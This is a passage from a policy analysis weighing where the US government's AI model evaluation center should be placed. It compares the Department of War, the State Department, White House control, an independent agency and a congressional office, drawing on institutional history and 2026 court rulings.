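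Keeping the evaluator out of the Department of War wouldn't have kept it entirely out of the dispute, because Trump's instruction applied to every agency. The NNSA had worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks for almost two years, but it told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Offices in the Commerce Department also removed Anthropic's products. The Center apparently tested Anthropic's models in June, but Lin had suspended Trump's instruction by then, so the tests don't prove that Commerce protected the Center.

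### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The Department of War has faced the problem of judging its own purchases before. In 1983, after complaints that the military services were too lenient when testing weapons they wanted, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. The office is the best American model for an independent tester inside a department that wants the product.

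The law gives the office several protections that the Center lacks:

- The president nominates the director, and the Senate must confirm the choice.
- The director answers to the secretary, with no under secretary in between.
- The director sends an annual report to Congress at the same time as to the secretary, who may comment on it.
- A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked.
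- The manufacturer's employees generally can't take part in the tests.

The arrangement can change decisions. In 2022 the office found that Microsoft's combat goggles gave soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then rejected the Army's request for $400 million to buy thousands more and paid for work on a better version. Without a separate report, lawmakers would have had to rely largely on what the Army told them.

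In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people would be far less than that, so most of the saving must have been in contractors and other support. Press reports linked the order to the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence programme, which the department had reason to want quickly.

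Losing half the office's staff doesn't necessarily halve the number of tests, because the military services have their own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the office existed to check their work. A smaller staff can still sign every report the law requires while examining each weapon less closely, and Congress might not notice for years.

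Hegseth could do this without breaking any of the protections on the list. The director kept the right to report to Congress but had far fewer people to find things worth reporting. Any department could do the same to an evaluator, and the Center would be more exposed because it has no statute so far. Congress could make a cut harder by giving the evaluator its own appropriation, setting a minimum number of staff, and requiring the secretary to give notice before reducing either.

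Copying the office's design also has limits. The office had begun to deal with AI, issuing a manual in December 2024 on testing weapons that use AI, but its methods suit equipment that takes years to develop, while a company may replace a model after a few months. The office also has power over production because the department is the buyer. The department can refuse to buy a model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

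### Civilian risks and publication

Most people who use AI will never use a military model. An evaluator in the Department of War would probably do good work on attacks against power stations and military networks, but it would give fraud, bad medical advice and discrimination much lower priority. The Center also concentrates on national security, so the effect of the move would at first be smaller than it sounds. The move would matter more if Congress later wanted the Center to examine a wider range of harms.

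ControlAI raised the legal limits on the Department of War's dealings with Americans as an objection to placing the evaluator there. These limits would affect some work more than others. Testing a model with invented prompts shouldn't raise many difficulties, but studying how people actually misuse one could, because developers' records contain their customers' conversations. Companies might be particularly reluctant to give the department these records, since its dispute with Anthropic was partly about surveillance of Americans.

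The Department of War publishes some unwelcome findings about its own equipment. Its operational test office's annual reports have criticised expensive weapons for decades, although since the 2021 edition some detail has appeared only in a restricted version. Those reports exist because a statute requires them. Without a similar duty for AI evaluations, the NSA's practice is a better guide to what outsiders would learn about AI models, and the NSA publishes advice but not its results. The Associated Press reported that Amos Toh complained about secrecy partly because of Michael's seat on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

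### Foreign partners

Foreign partners would probably react in different ways. The Center has a memorandum with the British institute on sharing research and model tests, according to Transformer. Britain's intelligence agencies already exchange secrets with the NSA, so moving the Center to the Department of War might help the two countries share classified results. Governments without such ties could find it harder to send a civilian scientist to work with a military office, or to accept its finding that a foreign company's model was unsafe. A warning about a Chinese model would be easier to dismiss if it came from the department that plans for a war with China.

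### Developers' willingness to share models

Several developers want contracts with the Department of War. OpenAI and Google have had agreements similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department around the time the department broke with Anthropic. They might give models to an evaluator in War more readily than to one in Commerce, since good results could help them win a contract, but they might submit the version they hoped to sell to the department. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions on its use than the public Claude and could not intervene when it detected a harmful request, so an evaluator would learn little about the safeguards on one by testing the other.

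Anthropic's experience would make a cautious company hesitate to work with the department. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about what the designation meant for them. In the same case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing the risks of their technology. An evaluator needs that openness because a developer's researchers often know best where a model is weak.

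Recruitment could suffer for similar reasons. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, an early version of the targeting system that the Super Intelligence Office now supports, and Google let the contract lapse. Attitudes in the industry have changed since, and some researchers would be glad to work on defence. But, as with a move to Energy, the Center would struggle if it lost even a few who would not.

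To reassure developers, Congress could put the Center in a separate agency within War and forbid procurement officials to see its results, but that ban would be hard to defend when the results mattered most. If the Center found a backdoor in a model that the department was about to install on a warship, nobody would want it to withhold the finding. But if Congress allowed an exception for serious dangers, the secretary would want a say in which dangers qualified, and in February 2026 Hegseth treated a disagreement over contract terms as a serious danger.

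## The Department of State as host

The Department of State has more negotiating experience than any other candidate host but is the least equipped to test AI models. It has spent decades negotiating limits on weapons and judging whether other countries comply, which could be useful because many of AI's dangers cross borders. It has no laboratories or supercomputers for testing models, and in 2026 the Treasury secretary took the lead in the government's AI talks with China.

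### Why AI safety needs diplomats

An AI model can do damage in a country that had no say in its release. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Center could test such an agent and perhaps find out what went wrong, but somebody else would have to explain the breach to the Australian government and agree with it on how to handle any future breach.

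Preventing harm can require diplomacy too. A government that holds back a dangerous model gains little if a rival releases one just as capable. The two could agree to hold back such models, but each would want to check that the other complied. State has long experience of checking compliance with nuclear weapons agreements. Its staff negotiate inspection rules, weigh the evidence and report to Congress every year on whether other countries are complying.

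State also has experience running a hotline. Since 1988 one of its offices has exchanged notices with Moscow around the clock, including warnings of missile tests, so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. An AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. He expected the work to need technical staff, possibly in the existing AI safety institutes.

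Export controls also depend on diplomacy. State licenses sales of American weapons, has a say in Commerce's licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses, and persuades allies to adopt similar rules. Allied cooperation matters a great deal for AI chips because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories depend on.

### The bureaus after the 2025 reorganization

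Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization in April 2025 that would close 132 offices and cut about 15% of domestic staff, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). That July the department laid off more than 1,300 people. Including voluntary departures, it expected to lose nearly 3,000.

The Center would have to work with at least four of the remaining bureaus:

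| Bureau | Reports to the under secretary for | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Arms control and international security | Treaties, verification, stopping the spread of weapons |
| Emerging Threats | Arms control and international security | Hostile uses of AI, cyberattacks, space security |
| Political-Military Affairs | Arms control and international security | Military cooperation and arms export licences |
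| Cyberspace and Digital Policy | Economic affairs | Cyber and digital diplomacy |

The Bureau of Emerging Threats is the most obvious place at State for an AI evaluator. State formally launched the bureau in March 2026, nearly a year after Rubio announced it. The diplomat Anny Vu leads it, and one of its five offices is for disruptive technology, according to Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats*.

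The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with adversaries, such as Iran, China, Russia and North Korea, that use technology for spying or military advantage (Security Today, *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, 2026). The Center's assessments of Chinese models would fit that purpose, but its tests of American models would fit less well.

Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that "hard security issues" would probably get less attention under the economic under secretary. Putting the Center in Emerging Threats would avoid that problem, but the Center would have to coordinate on cyber risks, one of its main subjects, with cyber diplomats in a separate chain of command.

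Little of the arms control wing's budget could pay for testing. The wing's under secretary, Thomas DiNanno (2026), told senators that he oversaw a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion. Almost $9 billion of that was foreign assistance, which probably leaves between $100 million and $200 million for diplomatic work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, thought the reorganization could give the wing more influence within the department, but found it unclear how State would pay for its programmes and staff.

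### The Gladstone report

In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned an ambitious plan for regulating AI. It hired Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded a year earlier, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm consulted more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at frontier developers and security officials in several countries, and published the plan in March 2024.

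*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes that the US government act in stages. It would first adopt interim safeguards, including export controls on the advanced AI supply chain, and use the time gained to build its own expertise. Congress would then establish a new agency to regulate AI developers. Finally, the United States would extend the rules abroad through treaties to create an international regulator.

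The plan's cover carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the government. Contractors' reports often include such a disclaimer, so it is weak evidence that officials disliked the recommendations. However, State doesn't appear to have adopted them as policy.

The report shows that some people at State took the dangers seriously before most of Washington did, but it does little to support State as a host. The department commissioned the analysis from an outside firm, which recommended a new domestic regulator rather than giving the job to State. Diplomacy came last in the proposed sequence, which makes sense because a country can hardly ask others to accept inspections it cannot carry out at home.

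### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. State's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology and a National Security Council official led the American delegation, and Commerce staff took part, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

In 2026 US-China talks on AI moved into trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held an AI dialogue in September as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later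 that month, the White House announced the channel and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Rubio still had a part in the discussions, but Bessent was their spokesman. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reported that on 10 November Rubio told reporters there had been conversations "at a technical level" and there was nothing to announce. The same day, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was also due to discuss testing standards with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen.

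After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An arms control negotiator would have wanted to settle which he meant, because the two versions differ over thousands of small decisions, such as whether a drone may choose its own route. Bessent didn't explain how either country could check that the other was complying.

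This is a good reason to give State's specialists a larger role in the talks, but a poor reason to move the Center. If Congress had moved the Center to State in 2025 to bring it closer to negotiations with China, Treasury would have been leading those negotiations a year later. A president can change the lead negotiator in a day, much faster than Congress could move the Center again.

State may be less inclined than Commerce to protect American companies' sales. In November Rubio and Bessent favoured tighter controls on chips for China, while Lutnick wanted a less restrictive approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). But that dispute was about keeping chips from a rival, so it is weak evidence of how Rubio would treat a dangerous American model.

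### Technical work with other countries

The Center already represents the United States in much of the technical work. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement listed several departments as partners for evaluations, but not State.

The main forum is an international network of government AI institutes. State and Commerce co-hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine other members attended, including Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. Before the meeting, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They compared methods for measuring its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. The institutes could do this testing themselves, so State's help was most useful in bringing the governments together.

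The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the work its members can most easily do together, because testers from countries with different AI laws can still agree on how many times to repeat a test, or how to tell whether a model performs worse in Swahili than in English.

The draft Great American AI Act would put Energy and NIST jointly in charge of American work on international AI standards and have them form coalitions with like-minded governments. China could join only if the US trade representative certified that it was complying with World Trade Organization rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The summary gives State no role in this work, even though the rule on China could make it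 harder for diplomats to negotiate common tests with Beijing.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The United States has placed technical specialists alongside its diplomats before. In 1961, at President Kennedy's request, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which was separate from the State Department but had offices in its building. ACDA's director advised both the president and the secretary of state. The agency helped negotiate the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one of its directors, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation in the first strategic arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union.

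ACDA also worked with the Defense Department on a 1967 verification exercise, which tested whether inspectors could tell if a country was destroying real nuclear warheads or fakes. The exercise took place at Atomic Energy Commission plants because ACDA had no weapons plants. More access improved the inspectors' results but also exposed secret design information. AI evaluators would face a similar problem if they tried to verify an agreement with China, since a thorough examination of a model could reveal how to copy it.

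#### Why it joined State

By the 1990s the Cold War was over and some of ACDA's work overlapped with the work of State's own bureaus. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish ACDA and other foreign policy agencies. President Clinton at first resisted, but in April 1997 he announced that ACDA would join State. Days later the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms had been holding up. Congress passed the merger in 1998, and ACDA, with about 250 employees, became part of State on 1 April 1999.

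There were reasonable arguments for the merger besides politics. Arms control specialists inside State might have more influence on foreign policy than a small agency that had to argue for a place in meetings. Congress allowed the new under secretary for arms control to attend National Security Council meetings, to preserve some of the ACDA director's access to the president.

#### What happened to the specialists

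Congress worried that diplomats would neglect treaty verification. In November 1999, less than eight months after the merger, it required State to have an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. It also set up a small fund to preserve verification technology, much of which belonged to other agencies.

State merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, reorganized them in 2010 and merged bureaus again under Rubio. Former officials told a Senate hearing in 2008 that experienced civil servants had left, particularly after the 2005 merger. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that State couldn't show that the merger had achieved its goals, partly because State had never clearly defined them or decided how to measure success.

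These losses don't prove that ACDA would have done better on its own. In 1973, when the agency was still independent, the Nixon administration cut its budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials, partly to satisfy senators who thought the first agreements with the Soviet Union were too generous. And after the merger, State was still able to negotiate a major treaty, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, in about a year.

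The Center would probably fare worse at State than ACDA's specialists did. Their knowledge was directly useful to the diplomats around them, at least while there was a treaty to negotiate or enforce, but most of the Center's tests help people decide whether an American company should release a product in the United States. A secretary of state looking to cut spending would have little reason to protect that work, especially in a year without AI negotiations.

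### A negotiating partner

State would also have reasons to soften a finding. In July 2025 Trump ordered the government to promote exports of American AI, and put the secretary of state in charge of the group that coordinates the financing. A warning about a model could upset a sale that State had helped arrange. A warning about an ally's model could be awkward too, and diplomats often prefer to raise such matters in private. In 2013 American diplomats confronted Russia about a suspected violation of a missile treaty, but State didn't publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. State may have had good diplomatic reasons to wait, but a developer can release several models in that time.

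State is not a plausible host. Transformer argued for it because of the department's expertise in diplomacy, but the government can use that expertise without putting model testers there. State would also have to hire nearly all the scientists and borrow the computers while recovering from large staff cuts. It would be a good partner if the government wanted an agreement requiring one country to check another's models. State's negotiators could settle who had access and what happened after a violation, while the Center worked out which tests could detect violations.

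Diplomats and the Center's staff would need to work together from the start. A diplomat might accept a limit on "dangerous cyber capabilities" without realising that a model's test score depends heavily on the software it runs with and how long it has to work. The Center's staff could prevent that mistake, but they might not know that a detailed description of their tests would reveal to the Chinese government which weaknesses most worried the US government.

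## White House control or an independent agency

While members of Congress discussed which department should host the Center, White House officials took over much of its direction, though it formally remained part of NIST. The White House removed one director and, according to press reports, later wanted some of the Center's senior staff to answer to the president's advisers. The traditional way to limit such control is to create an independent agency, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect the head of one from the president.

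### How control moved in 2026

The White House first intervened in April, four days after Collin Burns became director. The Associated Press called his departure a firing, while MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic. The law did not protect Burns from removal, so an objection from the White House was enough to undo his appointment in either case. If the law had protected him, the difference would matter, because an official who resigns on request gives up that protection.

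A senior Commerce official said Lutnick asked Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the Center around April, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on CNA. If that is true, Lutnick may have invited the White House in himself. A White House official attributed the later changes to coordination problems with Commerce. Both officials had a reason to make their own side look good.

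Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. While he was director, the Center became much less visible because the Commerce Department took down the description of the Center's developer agreements in May and the administration stopped its publications in June. Transformer did not identify who ordered either change, so the White House's role is uncertain. Testing continued, according to two people familiar with the Center's work.

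Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported a department official's claim that the appointment had been interim from the start. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the Center's acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his own arrival from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, only two weeks earlier. In October CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced that it had hired Fall as a vice president. On 8 November, 16 weeks after Fall's resignation, the Center still had no permanent director.

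On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials, whom it did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Four weeks later, two former officials described to the Associated Press an informal reporting arrangement that sounds looser. The planned move may have become an informal arrangement, or the two reports may describe different stages of the same change. All the sources are anonymous, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the Center. But the two outlets relied on different people, and both described the White House gaining control, so that part is probably right.

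### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026, the Center's last-minute tests apparently made little difference. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the technology's capabilities. The Center published no results, so outsiders don't know what its staff looked for or whether they thought the restrictions were justified.

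The Commerce Department formally made the decision. But Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, and four of them worked in White House offices: Cairncross, staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and policy assistant Walker Barrett. Transformer also named David Sacks, who had already stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, as having influence over the outcome. Lutnick appeared to have less influence.

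The argument, much of it among the president's own advisers, continued after the models went offline. Bessent and chief of staff Wiles pressed to restore access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

Commerce's power to impose export controls mattered because without it the government would have had to rely on persuasion. But that power did not give Lutnick control of the decision, and the Center gained little from being in the same department as the officials who could issue the order. Moving the Center to a department with stronger powers might not help either, since the president's advisers could take over that department's decisions too.

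A statute could help more by requiring officials to obtain a technical finding before they restrict a model. Export control law did not require a test by the Center, and it exempts most such decisions from the usual court review, so nobody had to show a judge what the Center had found. If the law had required a written finding, officials could still have overruled the Center, but they would have left a record.

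### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House released few details, and much of what is known comes from press accounts of the group's charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

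- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management
- Emil Michael, the War Department official who wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic

Vice President JD Vance, Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

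The Force has 120 days to send Trump and Wiles a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should make AI companies report security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. The Force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

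At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models (RedState, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The Center already works on all three. Yet up to December the Force had no publicly known authority over the Center and no announced plan to use its tests. When the Associated Press asked about the Center, the White House replied with a statement about the Force and the council's study. The council can hardly build its own testing programme in a few months, so it may turn to the Center for evidence. Kratsios co-chairs the council, which would make that easy to arrange.

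The Force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September. They voluntarily promised internal controls, risk reviews and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that the first meeting had set out a way to make sure the companies carried out the Accord. Three weeks later, the administration had not publicly explained how it would monitor them.

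Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government tests would play if companies also hired outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays and look for a more agreeable one. It can also refuse to work with the Center, but it cannot choose a different federal evaluator.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Clayton expects AI rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. These are odd models for the Force, since Congress designed both bodies to work at some distance from the president.

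### Reporting to the White House

The main attraction of a White House reporting line is influence, though this advantage is uncertain. If the Center's senior staff had reported to Cairncross in June, someone involved in the Mythos decision would have known their results and had a reason to mention them. But if Lutnick did invite Cairncross to co-manage the Center in April, Cairncross already had access to its work, and its tests still had little influence on the decision.

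The argument that White House control would improve coordination is stronger. Classified testing involves the NSA, Energy, Homeland Security and other agencies, and no official in Commerce can order them to lend staff or share intelligence. White House offices can't always do so either, but they speak for the president and regularly settle disputes between departments. If a developer plans a release in three weeks, a call from Cairncross might do more to secure that help in time than a well-drafted agreement between agencies.

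The White House could ask for more money in the president's budget, and Republicans in Congress might listen. It could not provide much itself, because Kratsios's office has had only about $8 million a year, less than the Center has had.

White House control is risky because the people who decide whether to restrict a model would also supervise the people who test it. The Center can now at least put a finding in writing before it reaches the White House. Under direct supervision, an adviser could narrow the question before testing began, or ask for new drafts until the finding suited a decision the president had already made. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The removal of Burns over a past employer gives little reason to think the White House was looking for such experts.

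Secrecy would depend on which officials supervised the Center. Presidents can claim executive privilege, a right to withhold their close advisers' advice from Congress, and the freedom-of-information law does not cover the National Security Council. But that law does cover Kratsios's office, and he and Cairncross both needed Senate confirmation. Kratsios answered questions about the Center at a House hearing in July. Congress would find it much harder to question Wiles, whose post does not require confirmation.

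The arrangement could also end as easily as it began, because an informal reporting line depends on the people at each end and no later official has to respect it. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the president's two leading AI advisers at the start of the term, both stepped down within two years. The staff may also have to satisfy Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross at once, and if a report disappeared, each of the four could plausibly blame another.

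Sending the evaluator's findings to the White House would provide much of the benefit of White House involvement. Congress could require that without letting the White House manage the people who write the findings, which is where most of the danger comes from. The House's AI Security and Innovation Act, for example, would give the director direct access to the White House without adding a new boss there. Congress could also require that its own committees get a copy of the findings, so that the White House could not quietly change them.

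The weakness of this compromise is that presidents tend to listen to people they have chosen. The White House would probably have ignored Burns no matter how directly his reports reached it. An evaluator may have to give up some independence to be heard, at least under this administration.

### An independent agency

Congress could instead place the evaluator outside the departments, under commissioners with fixed terms whom the president could not freely dismiss. It could have its own budget and a duty to publish its results. It would not report to a secretary who had data centres, weapons programmes or exports to protect. Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board similar independence in 1974.

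#### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it under him. They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the limits on removing FTC commissioners.

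Chief Justice John Roberts said the FTC's work was executive because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. A licensing agency like the one in the draft Great American AI Act would also write binding rules, so Congress almost certainly could not stop a president from firing its leaders.

Roberts also denied that protecting an agency from the president takes it out of politics. He thought such protection often makes the agency more dependent on Congress, and that voters can assign blame more easily when one person is responsible. Like Lewis and Selin's point about accountability, these arguments are weaker for an office that only tests. The three dissenting justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the majority had upset more than a century of practice.

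#### What the ruling leaves open

The present Center does none of the three things Roberts listed. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power but acknowledged that some offices Congress creates may have no such power. It cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that tested models only with companies' consent and then reported the results might fit that description, and Congress might be able to protect its head from removal.

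This is a weak basis for a new agency. The Court's examples of bodies chartered by Congress without executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, none of them part of the government. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. That board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can also compel companies to provide evidence, so an evaluator that relied entirely on voluntary cooperation would have a somewhat better case for protection.

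Mandatory testing would weaken that case. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and ordering a developer to hand over its model would probably qualify. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an evaluator power over developers and protecting its head from removal by the president.

Congress could instead leave the Center in a department and limit the secretary's right to fire the director. The director would probably be an "inferior officer", meaning an official with limited authority who works under a superior other than the president. The Court has twice upheld limits on removing such officers, but the new ruling may have cast doubt on those decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It is also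 unclear whether a president could bypass the secretary and fire the director.

The possible exception for the Federal Reserve offers an AI evaluator little help. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove a Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service read the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described it more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, the Reserve's special position is based on its resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and AI testing has no comparable history.

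#### Other ways to protect an evaluator

Congress has other tools besides limits on removal, but each has a weakness.

| Protection | What it would do for an evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Let a director stay when the administration changes | The president can fire the director early |
| Senate confirmation | Let senators question and reject a candidate | The post may stay empty |
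| Minimum number of members or votes for a decision | Make it harder for one party to act alone | A few vacancies can stop the work |
| Separate budget | Stop a department from diverting the money | The White House can still seek cuts |
| Duty to publish | Release findings whoever is director | Officials may classify results or miss deadlines |

Senate confirmation can leave an agency without a confirmed leader, as it did at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. By November 2026, CISA had gone without a confirmed director for all of Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. Several senators had delayed his first nominee, Sean Plankey, who withdrew in April. One of them, Ron Wyden, wanted the agency to release a report on telecommunications security first. He was still waiting for it in late October.

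Rules requiring a minimum number of members can backfire in a similar way. In January 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases. A president who disliked an AI commission's findings could stop its work by firing enough commissioners. Requiring votes from both parties would also slow the commission down, a serious drawback when a developer plans to release a model within weeks.

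A duty to publish is more promising. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies do their work. A publication rule would apply equally to an independent director and a loyal supporter of the president. Congress could also let outsiders sue if a report missed its deadline, all without moving the Center out of NIST.

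#### Cost, delay and politics

An independent agency, like a separate Commerce agency, would have to pay for support that NIST now provides, and it would take time to establish. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. The Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013.

The later history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is also discouraging, because it shows that secure funding can't protect an agency whose own leader wants it to do nothing. The bureau's director had a five-year term and protection from dismissal, and its money came from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal in 2020. In February 2025, after Trump had fired the director, the acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop work.

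If Congress gave an AI agency strong powers because it trusted the agency's independence, a later ruling could also put those powers under the president's control. In *Slaughter* the Court noted that in past cases it had struck down only the limit on removing officials and left the rest of the law in place. Lawmakers could write a clause cancelling the agency's powers if that limit were struck down, but then a lawsuit against the agency might end federal testing.

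A bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The incoming Democratic majority in the Senate will be 11 seats short of the two-thirds needed for an override. Trump is unlikely to sign a law creating another independent agency so soon after winning the right to fire the heads of existing ones.

#### An evaluator that works for Congress

The Supreme Court left Congress free to establish independent agencies to help with its own work. The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office, a legislative branch agency whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A similar testing office could send its results directly to Congress, and the White House could not order it to stop publishing them.

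A congressional office could not license auditors or block a release, because Congress is not allowed to carry out the laws it passes. The office would need developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it would depend on the executive branch for much of its intelligence about threats. Companies might prefer to share their models with officials who can approve an export or a contract.

An office within Congress can also lose its funding. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions. In 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers, Congress closed the office by defunding it.

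## Dividing the tests among departments

Every candidate host lacks something that another department has. NIST has no weapons secrets, Energy knows less than the NSA about ordinary hacking, and War depends on Energy for the design of nuclear weapons. The government could avoid choosing between them by leaving the Center in a civilian department to deal with developers and asking specialist agencies to run only the tests that need their secrets. President Biden ordered this arrangement in October 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in June 2026, but the Center still partly follows the arrangement.

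### Biden's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the Center the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The Center would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models' ability to act on their own. Energy would lead all nuclear tests, including unclassified ones. Other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields.

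Counting from the memorandum's date, 24 October 2024, the main deadlines were:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Be ready to run classified cyber tests | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Be ready to run nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly the NNSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Test at least two models before release | The Center | 22 April 2025 |
| Complete the first nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy | 22 April 2025 |
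| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the Center | 22 May 2025 |
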